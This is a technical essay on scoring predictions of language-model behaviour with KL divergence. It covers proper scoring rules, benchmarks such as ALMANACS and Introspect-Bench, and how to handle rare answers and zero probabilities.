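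Painsky and Wornell report that only KL divergence and its multiples have both properties: the average divergence is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the distributions, and the divergence never rises when the same operation is applied to both distributions. This result requires at least three possible answers. With only yes and no, the squared difference between the two probabilities also has both properties, because no such operation can increase the difference. In *Information Measures*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) found that the two-answer case differed from the case of three or more in three of the four problems they studied.

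### Scoring only the answer that occurred

The log score depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the answer that occurred. Statisticians call such a score *local*. With three or more possible answers, the log score is the only score that is both proper and local, apart from rescaling and added terms that don't depend on the prediction.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of this in 1966 for students who assign probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice test. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, arrived at the log score while looking for a way to choose experiments for scientists who can't say what their results are worth. He showed that choosing the experiment with the most expected information is equivalent to using a score that is proper and local.

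McCutcheon's version of the proof is short. Let the score be f(q), where q is the probability given to the answer that occurred. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, a prediction of q₁, q₂ and q₃ has an expected score of

p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃)

Now move a tiny amount of predicted probability from the second answer to the first. If the score is proper, this can't improve on the true distribution, so the gain on the first answer must cancel the loss on the second when q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂. Writing f′ for the slope of f, this means

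p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

With three answers, p₁ can stay fixed while p₂ varies, because p₃ can change to keep the total at 1. The product x f′(x) must therefore be the same constant for every x, which is true only of the logarithm and its multiples. The proof assumes that f is differentiable, but McCutcheon shows that the result holds without this assumption.

With two answers, p₂ is 1 − p₁. The equation then only links the slope at p to the slope at 1 − p, and many functions satisfy it, including −(1 − q)², a form of the squared difference. Every score for a yes/no question is local, since the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other. Locality is therefore not a reason to choose KL divergence for a benchmark such as ALMANACS, where all the questions are yes/no.

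McCutcheon argues that locality is desirable, using an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Similarly, a target model that can refuse answers yes or no only if it doesn't refuse. Suppose one predictor gives refuse, yes and no probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, another gives 70%, 15% and 15%, and the target model refuses. Squared differences penalise the first predictor more, 0.140 against 0.135, although both gave refusal the same probability and the outcome didn't test how they split the rest between yes and no. The log score gives them equal penalties because it uses only the 70% that each assigned to refusal.

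Locality also has a practical advantage for free text. The log score needs only the probability of the response that occurred, which a language model used as the predictor can compute. A squared-difference score over whole responses would also need the squared probabilities of all the responses that didn't occur, and there are too many of those to list.

Critics object that a local score ignores how close a wrong prediction was. If a target model rates an essay 5 out of 5, a predictor that put most of its probability on 4 gets no more credit than one that put most on 1, provided both gave 5 the same probability. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that reward near misses. This is a good reason to consider scores other than KL divergence for ratings and other ordered answers, but it matters little for unordered categories such as refuse, yes and no.

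The philosopher James Joyce proposed a condition that conflicts with locality in another way. He suggested that if two different predictions do equally well on some outcome, their midpoint should do strictly better. Consider two predictions that both give a refusal 70%, but split the rest between two other answers as 10% and 20% or as 20% and 10%. Their midpoint is 70%, 15%, 15%, and if the model refuses, the log score gives all three the same result. McCutcheon replies that moving probability between two answers that didn't occur brings a prediction neither closer to the truth nor further from it. Joyce later treated the condition as optional.

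For yes/no questions, Painsky and Wornell give an argument for KL divergence that doesn't depend on locality. They prove that KL divergence, multiplied by a suitable constant, is at least as large as the divergence of any other strictly proper score that is smooth and convex and meets some technical conditions. A low KL divergence therefore guarantees a low error on all these scores. For the squared difference, the constant can be 1. In the expense-claim example, the squared difference is 0.04 and the KL divergence is 0.092.

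A small KL divergence guarantees a small squared difference, but not the reverse. If a behaviour occurs in 3% of responses and the predictor says 0.01%, the squared difference is only 0.0009, but the KL divergence is 0.142. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how people will use the predictions can treat KL divergence as the cautious choice.

### Why the order of the distributions matters

All these arguments apply to D(P‖Q), with the observed distribution first, which people often call *forward* KL divergence. The *reverse* KL divergence, D(Q‖P), is also zero only when the distributions match, but it doesn't come from a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades one answer at a time, so its average over many runs weights each answer by P(x), the frequency with which the target model gives it. Reverse KL divergence weights each answer by the predictor's own probability and puts P inside the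 logarithm:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

No set of grades for single answers averages out to this.

As a result, an unsure predictor no longer does best by reporting the mean of its beliefs. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a behaviour rate of 0.1% and 10% probability to a rate of 50%. The mean is about 5.1%, which is the best report under forward KL divergence. Under reverse KL divergence, the best report comes from a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the possible probabilities together instead of adding them. That report is only 0.2%, so it barely reflects the 10% chance of a serious problem.

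The two directions also reward different errors. Suppose a target model answers yes in 50% of runs, answers no in 49% and refuses in 1%. One predictor spreads its probability almost evenly, while another is nearly certain of yes:

| Predicted yes, no, refuse (%) | Forward KL divergence (nats) | Reverse KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 0.352 | 0.892 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 1.571 | 0.621 |

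Forward KL divergence gives a better score to the first predictor, which greatly overestimates refusals but allows for both common answers. Reverse KL divergence gives a better score to the second, which assigns almost no probability to an answer that the target model gives about half the time. Reverse KL divergence mostly penalises predicting things that the target model rarely does, so a predictor can score fairly well by describing one common answer and ignoring another. For someone trying to anticipate a model's behaviour, ignoring a common answer is usually a worse mistake than overestimating a rare one.

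Small samples make the reverse direction almost unusable. If a predictor gives a behaviour a probability of 3% and is exactly right, there is a 54% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 20 runs. The measured rate is then zero, which makes the reverse KL divergence infinite, while the forward KL divergence is about 0.03.

The average of the two KL divergences isn't proper either. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for yes/no questions, a divergence that treats P and Q symmetrically can come from a proper score only if it depends solely on the squared difference between the two probabilities. The average doesn't meet that condition.

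The formula is easy to write the wrong way round. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues define their divergences in a way that yields forward KL divergence for the log score, but the formula they print puts the forecast first. An evaluator can check which direction their code uses by giving it a single observed answer and a prediction of 60% for that answer. Code that computes the forward direction returns the surprisal, 0.511 nats, while code that computes the reverse returns infinity or an error.

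## Evaluations that score predictors by KL divergence

Few published evaluations score predictions of a language model's behaviour by KL divergence. The most detailed is still ALMANACS, which Mills and colleagues first posted in December 2023. In 2026, other researchers used the same score to study how well a model predicts its own behaviour, how much of its reasoning can be deleted without changing its answer, and the effect of editing one of its neurons.

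### How ALMANACS works

Mills and colleagues picked 12 topics related to safety, including hiring decisions, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4 wrote several hundred question templates for each topic. Each template is a short yes/no scenario with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single person, and the blanks cover details such as the group's size and the single person's identity.

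Mills and colleagues dropped the templates on which the target model's answers barely varied. From the rest, they kept the 15 per topic on which a logistic regression predicted worst. Each template supplied 500 training questions and 50 test questions, for a total of 90,000 training and 9,000 test questions per target model.

Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a predictor can't succeed just by interpolating between familiar cases. The questions also have no agreed right answer. If they were about calculus, an "explanation" that only taught calculus would help a predictor without revealing anything about the target model.

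The two target models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl (3 billion parameters) and vicuna-7b-v1.3 (7 billion), were small even in 2023. Both are open, so Mills and colleagues could read and renormalise the probabilities of yes-like and no-like tokens. For a commercial model that does not expose these probabilities, estimating them from 20 runs per question would require 180,000 responses for the test questions alone.

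The main predictor was GPT-4. For each test question, it read the ten most similar training questions from the same template, along with the target model's probability of yes for each. It then reasoned step by step and gave its own estimate for the new question. In the control condition, GPT-4 saw only these ten examples. In the other conditions, each example came with an explanation of one of four kinds:

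- *Counterfactual*: a similar question on which the target model's probability of yes was more than 20 points higher or lower.
- *Rationalization*: the target model's own account of why it gave its answer.
- *Attention*: the 25 words or word pieces with the most weight in the target model's last attention layer.
- *Integrated Gradients*: a similar list of 25, from a method that estimates how strongly each piece of the input affected the answer.

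GPT-4 never saw an explanation of the test question itself, since that could have given away the answer.

### What ALMANACS found

The table gives the average KL divergence in nats for a few topics and the mean over all 12 topics. "Average answer" is a predictor that always gives the target model's average probability of yes for that template.

| Target model and topic | Average answer | Logistic regression | GPT-4, no explanation | Counter-factual | Rational-ization | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
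|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flan-alpaca: hiring decisions | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| flan-alpaca: moral dilemmas | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| flan-alpaca: sycophancy | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| **flan-alpaca: all topics** | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| vicuna: hiring decisions | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
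| vicuna: situational awareness | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| vicuna: sycophancy | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| **vicuna: all topics** | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 beat the simple predictors on average, though logistic regression came close. GPT-4's mean KL divergence of 0.10 for flan-alpaca is about the penalty for predicting 60% when the truth is 80%. None of the explanations reliably improved on the control. The clearest gain came from counterfactuals on flan-alpaca's sycophancy questions, where the KL divergence fell from 0.19 to 0.15, but predictions for vicuna on the same topic got slightly worse. Interpretability tools also gave no benefit on CHIVE, a later benchmark that scores predictions differently.

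A null result like this could mean that the explanations were uninformative or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. To distinguish these possibilities, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with a simple formula that gives each of the five phrases a score, multiplies the scores by fixed weights and turns the total into a probability. They could then write explanations they knew were true. Without an explanation, GPT-4's KL divergence was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always giving the average answer. A vague description of which phrases pushed towards yes or no reduced it to 0.30, and the actual weights and scores reduced it to 0.16.

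So GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation, at least of a simple formula. The explanations of the real models look much less useful. In the example Mills and colleagues print, the attention list includes words such as "would" and "choose", which appear in the question regardless of the scenario's details. The rationalizations cover the case at hand but contain little about how the answer would change in a different one.

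GPT-4 may still have ignored helpful material in the explanations. In the samples of its reasoning on the real target models, it never explicitly refers to them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns more generally that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations they receive. If a predictor already does well from the examples alone, an explanation can improve its predictions only a little.

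Mills and colleagues also had ten human annotators, working 40 hours each, make predictions for 1,848 prompts from five of the topics. Overall, explanations made no clear difference to their predictions either, but rationalizations and the lists of important words did help the annotators with hiring decisions, though not GPT-4. People were worse predictors than GPT-4 on almost all the tasks. Mills and colleagues conclude that ALMANACS is more likely to miss a real benefit for people than to show a false one. The null result is therefore stronger evidence about automated prediction than about human understanding.

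### Whether the three scores agree

Mills and colleagues reported total variation distance because it is easy to understand and always lies between 0 and 1, although it isn't a proper score. They added Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predictor ranks the questions from least to most likely to get a yes. It ignores the percentages beyond their order. If the true rates on three questions are 30%, 40% and 50%, predictions of 70%, 80% and 90% get a perfect 1.

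All three scores support the main finding, but they give different results for the simple predictors. One simple predictor, "nearest question", copies the target model's answer to the most similar training question.

| Target model and predictor | KL divergence (lower is better) | Total variation (lower is better) | Spearman (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flan-alpaca: average answer | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
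| flan-alpaca: nearest question | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| flan-alpaca: GPT-4, no explanation | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| flan-alpaca: GPT-4, with explanations | 0.09–0.10 | 0.14 | 0.67–0.69 |
| vicuna: average answer | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| vicuna: nearest question | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| vicuna: GPT-4, no explanation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| vicuna: GPT-4, with explanations | 0.08–0.10 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.75–0.79 |

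(These are means over topics. The rank correlations for individual topics are identical for the two target models, which looks like a printing error.)

For flan-alpaca, copying the answer to the nearest training question predicts better than the average answer on two of the scores but clearly worse on KL divergence, probably because a copied answer can be extreme, while an average rarely is. Suppose the target model says yes 40% of the time on a test question and 98% of the time on the nearest training question, and the average is 60%. The copied prediction is about three times as far off as the average in percentage points, but its KL divergence is 21 times as large (1.68 against 0.081), so a few such misses can outweigh many good predictions.

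The same thing probably explains the odd KL divergence of 0.27 for rationalizations on vicuna's situational awareness questions. The control scored much better there, at 0.12, but the total variation distance was 0.12 in both conditions. A few predictions very close to 0% or 100% could produce this pattern. This topic also accounts for nearly all of the gap between rationalizations and the control in vicuna's overall mean KL divergence. If the 0.27 were 0.12, the mean for rationalizations would be 0.08, the same as the control.

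Together, the KL divergences and total variation distances suggest that GPT-4 made a few overconfident predictions about vicuna on one topic. A reader who saw only the KL divergences might conclude that rationalizations mislead GPT-4 about vicuna, which is a good reason to report both metrics.

### Introspect-Bench: predicting one's own conclusion

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, including predicting a particular word in the model's own answer. It uses KL divergence to score predictions on ethical dilemmas, where the model has to predict the conclusion it will reach after reasoning, without doing the reasoning first.

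Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. Each dilemma offers two options, A and B. Three judge models estimated how likely they would be to choose each option, and Naphade and colleagues kept the 196 dilemmas on which the judges disagreed most.

The target model answers each dilemma under three kinds of prompt:

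- *After reasoning*: it thinks through the dilemma step by step and then states its probabilities of choosing A and B. The average over ten runs is the observed distribution, P.
- *Prediction*: the prompt announces that the model is about to reason through the dilemma, tells it not to solve it yet, and asks what probabilities it will give afterwards. It may output only the two numbers. The average over ten runs is one predicted distribution.
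- *Immediate answer*: the model states its own probabilities of choosing A and B straight away. This serves as a rival prediction.

Naphade and colleagues compare the KL divergence from P to the prediction with that from P to the immediate answer. If asking for a prediction only elicited the model's immediate answer, the two would be about equal. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 70% after reasoning, but it predicted 60% and its immediate answer gave A 95%. The prediction scores 0.022 nats and the immediate answer scores 0.324, so the prediction is much closer to P.

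Naphade and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, using five levels of reasoning effort for P, from none to extra high. The average KL divergence was much lower for the predictions than for the immediate answers. They take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their longer-term behaviour without having to simulate it.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model could get the same result by being cautious. In the example above, always answering 50% would score 0.082, also much better than the immediate answer. A prompt about a "future version" of the model may just produce less extreme numbers, which score better under KL divergence if the immediate answers are overconfident. It would be useful to compare the results with a fixed 50% prediction and with predictions by other models.

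Elsewhere in the paper, Naphade and colleagues found that, across their tasks, models were generally better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). This is better evidence of self-knowledge, but they don't list GPT-5.2 among the models in that experiment.

P consists of probabilities that the model *states* after reasoning, not counts of its actual choices, and the two can differ greatly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test in which the target was to give one of two answers 70% of the time, which requires a gap of 0.85 nats between the log probabilities of the two answers. The measured gap was 6.50 nats without the instruction and 14.75 with it, so the model would have given the same answer practically every time.

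If the same is true of the dilemmas, the ranking could flip. Suppose the model states 70% for A but chooses A every time. The prediction of 60% then scores 0.511 against the model's choices, and the immediate answer of 95% scores 0.051. The GPT-5.2 result therefore shows whether the model can predict the probabilities it will state. An evaluator who wants to know what the model would do has to give it actual choices and record what it picks.

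Averaging the ten runs may also help less than it seems to. According to the appendix, most generations used temperature 0, at which runs tend to be nearly identical. If these ten runs did too, they would mostly repeat the same reasoning, and their average wouldn't capture how often the model reaches a different conclusion.

### How much reasoning can be deleted

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used KL divergence in 2026 to compare ways of shortening a model's reasoning. To find the sentences that matter most, they took partly finished reasoning from the open model Qwen3-32B on 41 questions, always kept the last five sentences, and deleted all but a few of the earlier ones. P is the model's distribution with the full reasoning and Q is its distribution with the shortened reasoning, so the target model in effect acts as the predictor.

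Two scores measure the change. The *answer KL* compares the model's probabilities for the options A to D after "So, the answer is:" is added. The *token KL* compares the model's probabilities at each token of the next sentence of the original reasoning, which is supplied to the model, and averages over the tokens. It uses only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat a token that is on one list but not the other.

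The methods for choosing sentences included keeping the most recent ones, asking GPT-5.2 to pick, and using the model's attention to find the sentences that its latest sentence drew on most. Another method tried each early sentence in turn, together with the most recent ones, and reported the best score. Choosing after the scores are known gives this method an unfair advantage, but it shows how much a single sentence can matter.

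No method did particularly well, and different methods did best on the two scores. Attention-based selection was best on token KL, which makes sense because attention shows what the model is using for its next few words. The method that tried every sentence did very well on answer KL. The best single sentence, such as a restatement of the problem, was often near the beginning of the reasoning, where attention was rarely high.

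One sentence could make a large difference. When the methods removed only one or two sentences, the gap between their scores was about as large as the gap between deleting nearly all the early reasoning and deleting none. But Ivanova and colleagues had already excluded cases in which deleting all the early reasoning gave a KL divergence below 0.1, so their averages describe reasoning whose early part mattered and would overstate the damage for typical reasoning.

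Ivanova and colleagues report the two scores separately for this task, but average them in a summary chart covering all nine tasks. The average is hard to interpret because a method with an answer KL of 0.10 and a token KL of 0.40 gets the same 0.25 as a method with the numbers reversed, although the first preserves the conclusion and the second preserves the wording. The answer KL alone is the right score for someone who wants a faithful summary of why the model reached its answer.

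In most of their other tasks, Ivanova and colleagues turned distributions into yes/no labels. For instance, to test whether a method could tell that Qwen was about to stop reasoning, they generated 50 continuations from the same point and kept the example only if at least 45 agreed. This gives clean labels but throws out the uncertain cases, where a predicted probability would be most informative.

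### Predicting the effect of an edit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30, a question it tends to answer with 17. They increased the activation of one neuron just before the model answered and measured how the probabilities of all 30 numbers changed. They used KL divergence to score a simple formula that estimated the effect on one prompt from the effects on others.

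The evaluation used 18 differently worded prompts. Each prompt's distribution after the edit was predicted by taking the median change in each number's log probability across the other 17 prompts, adding it to the prompt's own log probability for that number before the edit, and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Compared with predicting no change, this cut the total KL divergence by 89.0% and improved the prediction for all 18 prompts.

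On one prompt, the edit changed the model's most likely answer from 17 to 15, and the formula did not predict this change. A prediction can make this error and still have a very low KL divergence. Suppose the edited model gives 15 a probability of 46% and 17 a probability of 45%, and the prediction swaps these two probabilities but is otherwise perfect. The KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but the prediction gets the most likely answer wrong. If users will see only the most likely answer, as they do at temperature 0, the evaluator should also check whether the prediction gets that answer right.

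Huang and Liu also used the rule for merged categories to locate the change, splitting the KL divergence between the edited and unedited distributions into a part for the first digit and a part for the choice among numbers with the same first digit. A version of their formula that adjusted only the first digit cut the error by just 38.5%. It could not predict a switch from 17 to 15, because both start with 1. This kind of breakdown is an advantage of KL divergence, because an evaluator can use it to find which part of a behaviour the predictor has failed to capture.

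The 18 prompts are closely related, and Huang and Liu made these estimates after seeing the data, in what they describe as a retrospective check. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would work on a new kind of prompt.

### Related evaluations

Some researchers report log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed and ranks predictors on the same data in the same order as KL divergence. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied groups of AI agents placed on a circle. Each agent read where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The researchers fitted three statistical models that need less computation than the agents to predict the probabilities of these actions, and scored the models by log loss on held-out data.

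In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini received descriptions of the same positions in three formats, one a short numerical summary and two of them histograms with different labels. Changing the format moved the action probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.344, compared with 0.092 between repeated measurements of the same format. Even the two histograms, which contained the same information, produced clearly different behaviour. A predictor fitted to one format could therefore score badly on another, even when the positions are the same.

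*UniCog* (2026) compares a small model's token probabilities with those of Qwen3-8B, a model about 16 times its size, on solutions that Qwen had written to maths problems. It calls the resulting KL divergence "quite low" considering the difference in size. This claim is hard to judge without a simpler predictor for comparison. Many tokens in a worked solution are almost determined by the ones before, so even a simple predictor could get a low average.

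KL divergence is also used to score language models' predictions of people. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) uses it to compare predicted and real distributions of quantities such as travel time. However, it reverses the order of the distributions, putting the predicted one first, which makes the score improper. It then takes the reciprocal so that higher scores are better, but averaging reciprocals over several quantities can rank models differently from averaging the divergences. These scores therefore shouldn't be compared with those from ALMANACS.

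Most recent tests of explanations score single answers rather than distributions. *ConSim* (2025) uses the share of correct guesses, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses exact matches and word overlap between the predicted and actual answers. These scores suit tasks where the target model nearly always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and they don't require token probabilities or repeated runs.

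*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also uses accuracy but, unlike ALMANACS, found that explanations helped. Its predictors receive a question, the target model's answer and sometimes the model's own explanation, then predict the model's answer to a similar question. Their predictions were more accurate with the explanations. The choice of score probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since explanations showed no benefit on any of the three scores in ALMANACS. A more likely reason is that the predictors had different amounts of other information. An explanation can add a lot when the predictor has only one previous answer, but GPT-4 in ALMANACS already had ten similar questions with the exact probability of yes for each.

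## Rare answers and zero probabilities

KL divergence is infinite if the predictor gives zero probability to an answer that the target model sometimes gives. That answer contributes P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) to the sum, and the ratio grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. One such error makes the average over an entire test infinite, so a predictor that is perfect on 9,999 prompts and makes this error on the last one gets the same score as a predictor that makes it on all 10,000.

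The opposite error, giving a small probability to an answer that the target model never gives, raises the divergence only slightly. That answer adds nothing to the sum, so the predictor loses only because it left less probability for the other answers. Setting aside 1% for such an answer raises the divergence by −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats.

The coding and betting interpretations both help explain the infinite penalty. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, point out that the ideal code for a forecast cannot record an outcome to which the forecast gives zero probability. Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, adds that a gambler who trusts such a forecast puts no money on the outcome and loses everything when it occurs.

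A probability of zero may not reflect what the predictor believes, since it can come from rounding a percentage or counting a small number of guesses.

### A true rate of 1%

A very small predicted probability gives a finite score, but that score can still be bad. Suppose a target model reveals confidential information in 1% of its responses to a prompt. The table compares six predictions of that rate.

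| Predicted rate | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.000100 | infinite |
| 0.0001% | 0.0100 | 0.000100 | 0.082 |
| 0.01% | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.0090 | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.0400 | 0.001600 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.008100 | 0.071 |

Suppose a model reveals a piece of information in 1% of its responses, or about 100 times in 10,000. A prediction of 0.01% implies one case and a prediction of 5% implies 500, so they miss by 99 and 400 cases. Absolute and squared error are therefore lower for the 0.01% prediction. KL divergence is lower for the 5% prediction because it uses the ratio between the actual and predicted probabilities, and 5% is too high by a factor of five while 0.01% is too low by a factor of 100.

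It doesn't follow that KL divergence always penalises underestimates more. The predictions of 0.1% and 10% are both wrong by a factor of ten, and the overestimate costs five times as much. For a behaviour with a small true rate P, the approximate costs of being wrong by a factor m are

underestimate: P × (ln m − 1 + 1/m)

overestimate: P × (m − 1 − ln m)

The logarithm of m grows much more slowly than m itself, so the overestimate always receives the larger penalty. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied a family of proper losses, one of which is nearly identical to KL divergence for rare events. A parameter sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The penalties balance when the parameter is 1.5, but the loss that resembles KL divergence has a value of 1, which penalizes overestimates more. KL divergence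 may therefore not reflect the priorities of a developer who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

### Behaviour that almost never occurs

Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is one in a million and the predictor estimates one in a billion. The behaviour's term in the sum is 0.000001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.000007 nats, and the term for the other answer brings the total down to 0.000006. Predicting 80.14% for an answer with a true rate of 80% gives about the same KL divergence. Yet if a company's model produces a billion responses a day, the behaviour will occur 1,000 times a day instead of the predicted once. Even a prediction of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would give a KL divergence of only 0.0002 nats.

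Each answer contributes its frequency times the logarithm of the ratio between that frequency and the predicted probability to the KL divergence. If the target model gives an answer 10% of the time and the predictor says 5%, the term is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069. Because the ratio counts only through its logarithm, an answer with a rate of 0.1% could contribute that much only if the predictor underestimated it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

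Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. If the model reveals confidential information in 1% of responses to a single prompt out of 1,000, and never on the others, predicting 0.01% for that prompt adds 0.000036 nats to the average KL divergence. Small errors on ordinary prompts will easily hide this contribution.

KL divergence rises sharply when a predictor treats a fairly common answer as nearly impossible, but barely changes when the predictor misjudges an answer that really is nearly impossible.

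### Removing the infinite scores

Evaluators have several ways to keep scores finite:

- *Clipping* raises every predicted probability below some floor ε to ε. For a yes/no question, the evaluator also lowers anything above 1 − ε to 1 − ε, so that the two probabilities still sum to one. With more answers, the evaluator has to rescale them.
- *Adding a constant* means adding ε to the probability of each of the k possible answers and dividing by 1 + kε.
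- *Mixing with a uniform distribution* replaces Q(x) with (1 − λ)Q(x) + λ/k, where λ is a small share such as 2%.
- *Capping* replaces any prompt's score above a limit C with C.

Adding a constant ε to the probability of each of k answers, then rescaling so they sum to 1, is the same as mixing in a uniform distribution with weight λ = kε/(1 + kε). For example, adding 0.01 to each of two probabilities gives the uniform distribution a weight of about 2%.

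The choice of clipping constant can determine which predictor scores better. Suppose a test has 20 prompts and the target model answers "yes" 80% of the time on each. Predictor A assigns "yes" a probability of 80% on 19 prompts and 100% on the last, which leaves "no" with a probability of zero. Predictor B predicts 60% on all 20, so clipping doesn't affect its score.

| Floor | Predictor A, average KL (nats) | Predictor B, average KL (nats) | Better |
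|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.092 | A |
| 0.01% | 0.067 | 0.092 | A |
| 0.0001% | 0.113 | 0.092 | B |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.251 | 0.092 | B |
| none | infinite | 0.092 | B |

The ranking changes at a floor of about 0.0009%. Programmers often pick a floor like 10⁻¹² just to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but here that choice determines the ranking.

Floors can also matter in a much larger test such as ALMANACS, which has 750 test questions per topic. A prediction of 0% on a question where the true rate is 50% scores 13.1 nats with a floor of 10⁻¹² and 1.6 nats with a floor of 1%. Nine such predictions would add about 0.16 nats to the topic's average with the lower floor and 0.02 with the higher one, but less than 0.01 to the total variation distance with either. With the lower floor, nine extreme predictions would therefore be enough to explain the odd gap of 0.15 nats between rationalizations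 and the control on vicuna's situational awareness questions.

A high floor creates a different problem, because all predictions below it get the same score. With a floor of 1%, a prediction of 0.001% scores the same as one of 0% or 0.9%. If the true rate is 0.001%, even the exactly correct prediction scores 0.010 nats. The floor should therefore be well below the lowest rate that the evaluator cares about. Parulekar and Liu's own loss also needs a small constant. They suggest dividing a hundredth of the lowest true rate by the largest factor by which an estimate might be wrong, which gives 10⁻¹⁴ for rates down to one in a billion and errors up to a factor of 1,000.

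Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a more elaborate fix. They tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a small language model output a particular token, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their score depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, so it is undefined when the estimate is zero. They replaced each method's estimates x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to give the best score against the true rates. But as Parulekar and Liu point out, nobody would have those true rates in a real deployment. The score therefore measures the method combined with a correction that its users couldn't make.

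### Which repairs break propriety

A repair breaks propriety if a predictor that knows about it can expect a better score by reporting something other than its beliefs. Adding a constant to the predicted probabilities does this, and the effect is largest for rare behaviour. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the evaluator adds 0.01 to the probabilities of both answers, then rescales them to sum to 1. A correct prediction of 1% becomes 1.96%, which scores 0.003 nats. An incorrect prediction of 0% becomes 0.98%, which gets a better (lower) score of 0.000002 nats.

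The evaluator can fix this by adding the same constant to the observed distribution too. The correct prediction then scores 0 again, and the prediction of 0% scores 0.004. Parulekar and Liu use the same idea. In the version of their loss closest to KL divergence, a predicted rate Q for a behaviour with true rate P scores

(Q − P) + (P + ε) ln( (P + ε) / (Q + ε) )

The score is zero only when Q equals P, and it stays finite when Q is zero. For example, if an answer's true rate is 1%, its predicted rate is 0% and ε is 0.01%, the score is 0.037.

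For yes/no questions, clipping is safer than adding a constant. Predictions between the floor and the ceiling don't change, and a predictor whose belief lies outside that range can't improve its expected score by reporting something else. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper, because all predictions below the floor get the same score. With three or more answers, rescaling the clipped probabilities to sum to 1 can mean that a predictor slightly improves its expected score by reporting zero for an answer it considers unlikely but possible.

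Clipping without rescaling is much worse. Suppose the target model gives one answer half the time and divides the other half equally among 50 answers, at 1% each. A predictor puts 100% on the common answer, and a floor of 1% then raises each of the others to 1% without reducing the 100%. The probabilities now add up to 150%, and the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/1) = −0.347, which is better than the 0 that a perfect prediction gets.

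Capping the score also makes it improper. The predictor in the earlier example is 90% confident that training removed a behaviour and gives a 10% probability to a rate of 0.5. Its honest prediction is the mean, 0.05, with an expected KL divergence of 0.129 nats. If the evaluator caps each prompt's score at 1 nat, a prediction of 0 scores 0 when the training worked and 1 nat when it failed, for an expected score of 0.100 nats. The predictor therefore gets a better expected score by ignoring a 10% chance of a serious failure.

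None of these problems arises if the predictor smooths its distribution before submitting it, because the evaluator then scores exactly what was submitted. For weather forecasts based on many runs of a simulation, Roulston and Smith add one fictitious run and divide it equally among the possible outcomes. If a predictor's distribution comes from 20 yes/no guesses, all of them "yes", this method gives "no" a probability of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. With 1,000 guesses, all "yes", the probability would be 0.05%. Unlike a fixed constant, this adjustment shrinks as the number of guesses grows.

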